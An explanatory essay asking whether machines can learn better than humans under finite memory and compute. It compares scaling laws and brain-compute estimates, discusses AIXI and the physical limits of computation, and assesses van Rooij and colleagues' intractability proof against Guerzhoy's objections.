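# Can machines learn better than humans with finite memory and computing power?

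## What the question asks and how human learning is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples or feedback, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The programs that now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations were all made this way. People also learn from examples and feedback, but they usually need far fewer, and their brains use only about 20 watts. People have asked whether a machine could learn better than a person for about as long as computers have existed. One common reason for doubt is that a computer has limited memory and can do only so many calculations per second, so its learning must presumably stop somewhere.

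Humans, like machines, learn with finite memory and computing power. A brain has a finite number of connections and one lifetime in which to change them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists limits that apply to every intelligent system. Physics caps the speed of signals and the amount of information that fits into a finite space, and it sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Some problems require more computation than anyone could supply, and others can't be solved by any computation. The report also describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner without these limits, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings at once and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run AIXI, so engineers can at best build an approximation of it.

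Every possible learner has limited memory and compute, so having limits doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people. The dispute is about where the limits lie (below the human level, near it or far above it) and when they will start to hold back progress. These are separate questions, since someone may think the ultimate ceiling is very high and still expect progress to stall within a few years because chips or text run short.

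### Five senses of "better"

"Better" learning can mean several things. A learner may end up with more skill, reach a given level of skill from less data (which researchers call sample efficiency), or reach it in less elapsed time. It may also master more subjects, or add new knowledge without losing the old.

A machine can do better than humans on one of these measures and much worse on another. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts its training at about 5 million games, and that of a larger version at 29 million. A person who played ten games a day for forty years would finish fewer than 150,000. After about three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It learned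 better than any human in final skill and elapsed time, but it needed at least thirty times as much data. It does poorly on breadth because it plays only Go. Its retention depends on what one counts, since a saved copy keeps its skill indefinitely, but the program stopped learning when its training ended.

Writers who disagree about whether machines are "intelligent" are often using different definitions. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* defines intelligence as sample efficiency and finds today's systems poor by that measure. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Breadth counts heavily in this score, so a system trained on much of the internet looks far better by it than by sample efficiency.

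### Parameters, tokens and the scaling law

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network repeatedly multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes them on. The adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, hold whatever the network has learned.

A language model is a neural network for text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows and slightly adjusts every parameter to make that token more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers then usually add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards its successes. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed, but the model can still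 take in text through its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. The window serves as working memory and empties when the session ends.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 100 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

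How much does a model gain from more of each? Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on too little text. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data.

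The formula quantifies the effect of finite resources, at least for this kind of learner. Finite memory affects the second term and finite data the third, while finite compute restricts both, since training compute grows with N times D. Hoffmann and colleagues found both exponents to be near 0.3, so ten times the parameters roughly halves the second term, and ten times the data roughly halves the third. The loss keeps falling as both grow, toward a minimum that no learner could get below. The terms add separately, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* stresses, so no number of extra parameters can make up for a severe shortage of text.

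L measures prediction error on text, and the formula does not relate that error to skill at law or chemistry. The formula also describes only one family of networks trained in one way. A different learning method could have quite different constants or a different formula, and the human brain may be an example.

### The human yardstick

The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and learning changes their strength. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as roughly one parameter, the brain has about 20 times as many. This comparison doesn't account for how much a synapse or a parameter can store.

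The brain's computing power is much harder to estimate, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists some of the difficulties in converting brain activity to floating-point operations: the exact timing of signals and the chemical surroundings of a cell can matter, and there is some randomness. The paper ultimately relies on Carlsmith, as does much of the literature.

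Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and compared four methods. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another scales up to the whole brain from a part that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex. A third sets an upper bound using the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically required to erase information. The last, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, is based on how much information the brain moves around.

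Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which produced a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's performance, or ten operations per second for each synapse, and gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and the field has no consensus. They also describe how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create, and the true minimum could be lower.

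At 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years of human learning (about 10^9 seconds) takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this figure for lifetime learning.

AI developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training, so Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the field, estimates undisclosed totals from the hardware a developer used or by counting a model's operations. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is a 2025 language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That record is probably out of date, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov (2026) infers from the available hardware that a leading 2026 model took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP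 to train and has about 10 trillion parameters. No laboratory has confirmed these figures.

How the two sides compare depends almost entirely on which brain estimate one accepts:

| Brain compute (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's training, in human lifetimes | Nesov's 2026 model, in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^22 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
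| 10^15, more likely than not enough | 10^24 | 500 | 1,300 |
| 10^17, high end of the plausible range | 10^26 | 5 | 13 |
| 10^21, under 10% chance that more is needed | 10^30 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |

A human life would involve more calculation than the largest training runs only if the brain did the equivalent of around 10^18 FLOP per second, ten times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. That is possible, but probably not true.

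If training already uses more compute than a human life, a shortage of training compute is very unlikely to be what keeps models from learning as people do, wherever they still fall short. The brain would prove that some method of learning can reach human skill with about 10^24 FLOP, and current methods would be getting less out of each operation. The brain's method may not be the best one possible, either. Forethought points out that people die long before they could take in enough data to make full use of 10^14 synapses, and that even specialists spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their specialty.

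There are fair objections to the comparison. A single training run covers law, medicine, dozens of programming languages and much else, more than any one person learns, so some of the extra compute goes toward breadth. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which did a great deal of work before any child was born. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues in reply that the human genome is far too small to hold the equivalent of a frontier model's trained parameters, which fill terabytes. On this view, evolution supplied a good learning method, and the learning happens within a lifetime. That seems right about stored knowledge, but finding a good learning method may be the part that takes the most computation.

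The energy use of brains and machines can be compared without translating neurons into FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates that a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, would use about 83 gigawatt-hours, as much electricity as Estonia uses in several days. A 20-watt brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years, roughly 1/16,000 as much. This gap does not make the machine a worse learner, because none of the five senses of "better" includes energy use, but it does affect how soon supplies run short.

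The question also covers memory. Carlsmith warns that memory, and the speed at which data moves in and out of it, is often a tighter constraint than compute. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synaptic weight and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) contains the first well-known guess about how much memory a machine would need. It proposes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected about 10^9 bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to be enough for a machine to play the game well, and thought the main difficulty would be writing the program. A model with 10 trillion parameters at four bits each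 occupies 40,000 times as much, though nobody knows how much of that it needs.

There are four competing views about how far machine learning can go. The first is that the human level is an accident of biology and the limits on machine learning are far above it. The second, which comes from the mathematical study of computational difficulty, is that human-like learning is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow beyond what any machine could have. The third is that progress will stall because present systems lack ways of learning that people have, and the fourth is that it will stall because each gain takes more resources than the one before. Supporters of these views disagree about what finite memory prevents a learner from learning, whether a machine can keep learning after its training ends, and whether it can learn from as little data as a person does. They also disagree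 about whether computing power can replace human-made data, how long supplies of chips, memory and text can keep growing, and whether AI can improve itself on the hardware it already has.

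## The case that the limits lie far above the human level

One argument for this view is that the human brain is very unlikely to be the best learner that physics allows. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that at least human-level learning is possible on that little power. But it evolved under constraints that had little to do with learning, such as having to grow from a single cell, live on whatever food its owner could find and fit through a birth canal. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

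The argument assumes that a computer can do whatever a brain does when it learns. Genewein and colleagues adopt the usual form of this assumption, that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They note that the physicist Roger Penrose, a well-known dissenter, proposed that consciousness may depend on new physics that no computer could simulate. If learning also depended on such physics, the brain's abilities would not be evidence of what machines can do.

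The science writer Marcus Chown (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the brain's 20 watts. In *AI and Quantum Computers*, he contrasts them with the megawatts or gigawatts that AI data centres use, and thinks a technology that needs exponentially more computing power for each small gain is very likely a dead end. The two conclusions could both be true, because Chown is judging today's methods, while the argument from the brain is about what any machine could do, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

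### What a digital learner can do that a brain cannot

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They list six advantages of digital learners, all of which grow as computers improve.

Three of these concern speed and capacity. A language model can take in several books in seconds. Better hardware also speeds up its internal processing, by running each step faster or running more steps in parallel. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it has also memorised large parts of the internet in training.

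The other three follow from the fact that a trained model is a file. Its owner can move it to a newer or more efficient computer, and can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first must wait more than a decade for one to train, whereas a model with 10 trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 5 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in about seven minutes. Finally, identical copies can pool what they learn directly, whereas people have to put what they know into words and the listener has to rebuild it. Each copy works out how its own experience should change the parameters, and the training program averages these changes and applies the result to all of them. In this way, a thousand copies that each spend a day on different work can learn from a thousand days of experience.

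One weakness of pooling, which Genewein and colleagues mention in passing, is that watching someone else act can leave out information a learner needs for making its own decisions. Suppose a model learns from records of a doctor's treatments. If the doctor gave a drug only to patients who looked strong, and the records don't mention how patients looked, the drug will seem to work better than it does. A learner that chose treatments itself could find this out by experiment.

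These advantages mostly help machines learn in less time, cover more subjects and retain what they learn. None of them reduces the amount of data a single learner needs, since a thousand copies that each learn for one day still use a thousand days of experience in total. They are strong evidence that machines can learn faster and more widely than people, but much weaker evidence that machines can learn from less data.

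Fast input might even be a handicap. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other because they can think far more than they can say or hear. A machine that can exchange data at enormous rates has less need for abstractions and may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, though they are unsure whether this is enough. They also list a related "abstraction barrier" among the things that could slow progress.

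Because models can be copied, "above the human level" can also describe a system of many copies working together. Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If enough copies could work together well, each would not have to be much cleverer than a person for the system to meet this standard, but how to organise them is an open problem.

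### The best possible learner

AIXI, the ideal learner with unlimited memory and compute, provides this view with a formal upper bound. It builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1964. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data comes from, and gave each one a starting weight that depends only on its length:

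weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

A 20-bit program thus starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program. As data comes in, the predictor drops every program whose output contradicts it, and then predicts whatever the remaining programs favour by total weight. (Programs can also output probabilities, in which case the predictor reduces their weights according to Bayes' rule and doesn't drop them.)

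A short proof shows why this takes so little data. Suppose a program of K bits generates a string of zeros and ones. A predictor gives every possible program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), and guesses each digit by a weighted vote of the programs that have matched the string so far. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the weights add up to at most 1. Each wrong guess removes at least half the remaining weight, because the programs that won the vote are dropped. The true program is never dropped, so the total can't fall below its weight of 2^(−K). The total can therefore halve at most K times, and the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the string is. If a 1,000-bit program could describe some part of the world, this predictor would make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting it. Genewein and colleagues state the general result that no method of prediction makes fewer errors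 on average over all computable environments with these weights.

AIXI adds actions and rewards to this. It calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action under the weighted mixture of hypotheses, and takes the best one. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an unfamiliar action has a high expected reward if the information it brings is likely to increase later rewards. AIXI stops experimenting once there is little left to learn.

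The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weights to measure any agent:

score = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. AIXI is defined to get the highest possible score, and people and present machines score lower.

This is a claim about averages, and a specialised learner can beat AIXI on the tasks it was designed for. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method used to train a language model, not with the trained model, which has already seen trillions of tokens. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference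 hardly matters after a very large amount of data, but it could matter a lot when data is scarce. Critics can also ask why performance averaged over every computable world should matter to people who live in one of them.

No computer can run AIXI, because calculating its weights would require identifying every program that runs forever without producing any output, and no general procedure can do that. A computer can instead test every program up to some maximum length for some maximum time. Such approximations improve as the two limits rise, but every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, each only as long as 12 or 13 characters of text. Running each of them for a single step would take about 2,500 times as many operations as training Grok 4. Genewein and colleagues consider more refined versions impractical too, including one that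 gives less weight to slow programs.

AIXI therefore shows that a best learner exists mathematically and that it needs very little data. We can't work out from this how far people fall below that learner, because nobody can calculate a person's Legg-Hutter score and nobody knows how short a program could describe the things people learn about.

### The physical limits in numbers

The physical limits are easier to calculate. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy for erasing a bit in 1961. MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) explains the reasoning. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into one. The memory then has fewer possible physical arrangements, so its entropy (roughly, its disorder) has gone down. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

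energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Twenty watts would pay for about 7 × 10^21 per second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it uses enough energy for 7 million erasures per operation. A floating-point operation normally erases many bits, so the brain is closer to the limit than this figure suggests, but there is probably still a lot of room.

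Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. The Works in Progress article *computers of the future* gives the example of the sum 3 + 5 = 8, where an ordinary computer throws away the 3 and the 5 once it has the 8. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer could instead keep enough information to run the calculation backwards. It would copy out the answer and then undo all its steps, which recovers the energy and leaves nothing to erase. This requires extra memory to hold the intermediate record while the calculation runs.

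Engineers have come close to the minimum energy for flipping a single bit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips for about five times that minimum. But it works at −269°C, and the refrigerator uses up much of the saving. If the factor of five refers to the minimum at that temperature, the total energy would be about five times the room-temperature minimum with a perfect refrigerator, and more with a real one. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, but the energy needed to pump out heat rises just as fast.

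The limits on speed and storage are much further away. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, derived a maximum rate of computation from two facts: matter of mass m contains energy mc², and in quantum mechanics a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. Bremermann's limit is c²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound, due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

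2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere that is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. A 5-terabyte model takes up 4 × 10^13.

The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* combines limits of this kind for an imaginary "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Its speed depends on the available energy, as Science News' *Going to digital extremes* explains. If all of its mass counts as energy, a slightly different form of the quantum speed limit allows about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, well below the Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches. Such a laptop is unlikely to be built, because it would consist of radiation at around 600 million kelvin.

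In October 2026, MIT Technology Review compared limits like these with existing machines in *How far can we push computing?* According to a summary of that analysis, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), the gap in speed is roughly 35 orders of magnitude. This is consistent with the limit for Lloyd's laptop, since one current AI chip does a few times 10^15 operations per second. The magazine considered this gap the hardest to close. The gap in energy is the smallest, with today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum. The magazine also found that the trends in chip density, energy efficiency and storage have slowed or stopped, but it described them as engineering regularities, not laws of physics.

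Energy is therefore the physical limit that matters most here, but it restricts the amount of calculation per joule, not the total. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains running on 20 watts each, so it can do far more calculation than a brain even if its hardware is much less efficient.

Some of the other limits that Genewein and colleagues list may restrict learning sooner. A learner testing whether a drug prevents a disease over five years must wait five years, unless it can simulate the patients accurately enough. Measurements have finite precision, and building things takes time and money. These limits affect learning from experiments much more than learning from text, mathematics or games, where a computer can supply the feedback. A machine could be far ahead of people in mathematics but only modestly ahead in medicine, for reasons unrelated to its memory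 or compute.

### How much better could the software be?

Neither AIXI nor physics gives a distance between human learning and the best learning software that ordinary computers could run. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to estimate it in 2025, because they needed a ceiling for their model of how far AI could improve itself on fixed hardware. They started from the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and asked how much more an ideal learner could get out of the same amount of compute. They identified seven inefficiencies in human learning and guessed what removing each would be worth, expressed as a multiple of training compute:

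| Inefficiency in human learning | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|
| Too little data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Little of the data bears on the skill in question | 3 to 10 times |
| The relevant material is poorly presented | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology restricts how the brain can compute | 3 to 100 times |
| Most people lack the best combination of genes | 3 to 10 times |
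| Evolution did not find the best learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| People must coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times |

Some of the limits on human learning are fairly intuitive. For example, few people learn everything from outstanding teachers. The biological limits are more technical. The brain can't use the same set of weights in several places at once, the way language models do. Each synapse also changes in response to what happens near it, whereas a training program can work out how every parameter contributed to an error and adjust them all together. To illustrate the limits of evolution, Davidson and Houlden point to the giraffe, which has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up to end close to where it began. They also note that the human genome limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10^9 bits, and that AI could write much longer algorithms.

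The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 9 × 10^13, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought that the high end looked extreme and that some gains might be counted twice, so they lowered it to 10 orders of magnitude.

Machines would start from well below the human level on this scale. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need about 10^28 FLOP of training, 10,000 times the computation in a human lifetime, and they put the shortfall in efficiency at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that gains this large have no precedent, which is a reason to doubt their figures. Their best example is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

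The largest factor in the table is also the most questionable. It comes from the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla law, which implies that a network should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point per second, or 10^9 in thirty years. Under the Chinchilla law, the brain should have had 2 × 10^15 data points, about 2 million times as many. Tamay Besiroglu, an economist who studies AI progress, calculated that a network with the right balance of parameters and data could match the brain's predicted performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

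James Tillman, who also works at Forethought, disputes this step in its podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Tillman objects that the estimate implies an absurd ideal, a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. The exact figures depend on how one applies the law. With 20 data points per parameter, the ideal brain for a lifetime's compute would still be far smaller than ours, with about 70 billion synapses (1,400 times fewer), and would need some 45,000 years of experience at one data point per second.

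Tillman's doubt seems justified, because the law fails badly when applied to people. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a network with 10^14 parameters trained on only 10^9 tokens should predict about as well as one with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. The second network is smaller than GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph but not much more. People clearly learn far more than this from their 10^9 seconds, so the brain must follow some other law, and nobody knows what balance of size and data would suit it best. Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary. If each second of sight, sound and touch counted as 2 million data points, the brain would have all the data the rule requires. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might scale quite differently, which is why their range for this factor starts at only 10.

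Without that factor, the other six still multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, before any reduction for double counting. Tillman's objection therefore lowers the estimate but doesn't bring it down to the human level. The remaining numbers are guesses, though, and the last one concerns teamwork more than learning. It seems very likely that learning software could be much better than the brain's, if only because people spend so much of their lives learning other things, but there isn't enough evidence to determine whether it could be a thousand times better or a billion.

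### From a distant limit to a working method

A distant limit doesn't mean that anyone knows how to approach it. Researchers writing on the physics of computation in Scientific American (1985) described the limits they had found as "terribly far away from the real limits of modern technology" and said they could not claim to be guiding engineers. Genewein and colleagues similarly concede that their list of limits offers little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

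More compute does not automatically close the gap either. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply searching harder fails at almost everything except toy problems, and fails even at chess. So even if intelligence is largely a search through possible explanations and plans, as some researchers believe, a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. Progress has come from methods that find the promising options without examining the rest.

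Genewein and colleagues offer an argument that current methods are on the right track. A predictor that makes small errors on a text can also compress it, because it needs to store only the places where its predictions went wrong. In this sense, Solomonoff's predictor is the best possible compressor. A large network that learns to predict internet text can be seen as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor that fits on real hardware and improves with scale. AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning, and developers now add planning to language models through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason at length before answering. Genewein and colleagues think this might lead to superintelligence, but they call the argument incomplete and don't rule out that basic flaws in current methods will soon become apparent.

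Recent mathematics is better evidence that current methods do not stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other examples, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Human mathematicians had not managed to prove this. However, mathematics is one of the few subjects in which a model can practise on an almost unlimited number of problems with reliable feedback, because a computer can check a proof.

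There could also be a good method that needs too much computation to use. AIXI's approximations have this problem, since the computation they need doubles with every bit of added complexity. Some researchers argue that every possible method for learning to behave as people do has the same problem.

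## The case that human-like learning is computationally intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that no current or future machine-learning method can, with a realistic amount of computation, learn to behave like a person. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so unlike Penrose's argument, theirs doesn't require new physics. In their view, a program that behaves like a person can exist, but finding it by learning from data would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

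### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, it is intractable.

Suppose one algorithm takes n³ steps and another takes 2^n. When n is 100, the n³ algorithm needs a million steps, and a chip that does 10^15 operations per second finishes in a nanosecond. The 2^n algorithm needs about 10^30 steps, or 40 million years on the same chip. In those 40 million years, a chip a thousand times faster could run the 2^n algorithm only up to an n of about 110.

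The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2^n assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

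### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and the situation's string has length n. Ingenia may use any learning method to look for a program that fits in the available memory of K bits.

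The program doesn't have to be very human-like. It only has to satisfy

probability of a human-like response ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" is that it is intractable.

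Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by reduction, showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another already known to be hard. The hard problem comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. In the version they use, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which is true.

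Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method examples from the source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

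If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find a useful one in some of its attempts. If none exists, a program can pass the test only by luck, which is very unlikely with enough fresh examples. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would let us solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

Strictly, this is a contradiction only if NP contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve, even one that can make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies that P ≠ NP. Like P ≠ NP, it is widely believed but unproved.

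Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests, and they expect the errors to remain large however much the systems improve. They argue that adding memory would raise K but leave the problem intractable. They also argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if the pieces were easy to make, putting them together would have to be intractable. They mainly dispute the claim by some AI companies that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

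### Whose behaviour does the proof cover?

The weak point is the step that gives the learning method examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, while this source can be almost anything a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on such a source. The procedure would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

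The proof works if AI-by-Learning means learning from any source, but then it isn't specifically about people. It shows that some efficient programs are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof would leave the mathematics unchanged, but the conclusion would be that no machine can learn to classify these photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no machine can learn to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey.

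Language models also make it difficult to apply the theorem to people. If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next token, a random guess among some 100,000 tokens is almost always wrong, and a language model does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples in general terms, arguing that apparent likeness disappears in rigorous tests and that performance can't keep up as situations become more complex. Rigorous tests may well find differences between models and people. But if the theorem applied to human writing, even a small lasting advantage over chance would be computationally infeasible, and nothing suggests that it is.

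Guerzhoy's objection reflects a general limit of NP-hardness results, which concern the worst case. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT is slow on some lists of conditions, but an algorithm can still be fast on the lists that come up in practice. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any list in which each condition mentions only two variables. Human behaviour is also highly structured, since people mostly write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has shown this structure makes human behaviour easy to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that learning remains hard despite it.

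Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones designed so that nobody can work out the rule from its inputs and outputs. A learner that saw only those inputs and outputs would fail, as would a human student. Guerzhoy replies that this is an unnatural way to select the data. Learning could be much easier if the examples included the person's intermediate steps, or a textbook or computer program that describes the algorithm.

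### Would the argument rule out learning by brains?

The theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including the one a child's brain uses. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that all human thinking may be tractable, because their result is about how hard it is to find the right program, not how hard it is to run it. This explains how an adult could think quickly even if the theorem applied to people, but not how the adult acquired that program.

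If learning language is intractable, children may inherit most of the ability and learn only the rest. But evolution would then have had to find the inherited part, also with finite resources. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a survey of arguments that language models are inherently limited, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable assuming P and NP differ, then either that assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. In the unlikely case, we would exist to notice the event only because it happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

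A less dramatic explanation follows from Guerzhoy's earlier paper. Learning from arbitrary sources may be intractable even though learning to behave like a person is not. In that case, the theorem would not make human learning mysterious or prevent machines from learning to behave like people.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

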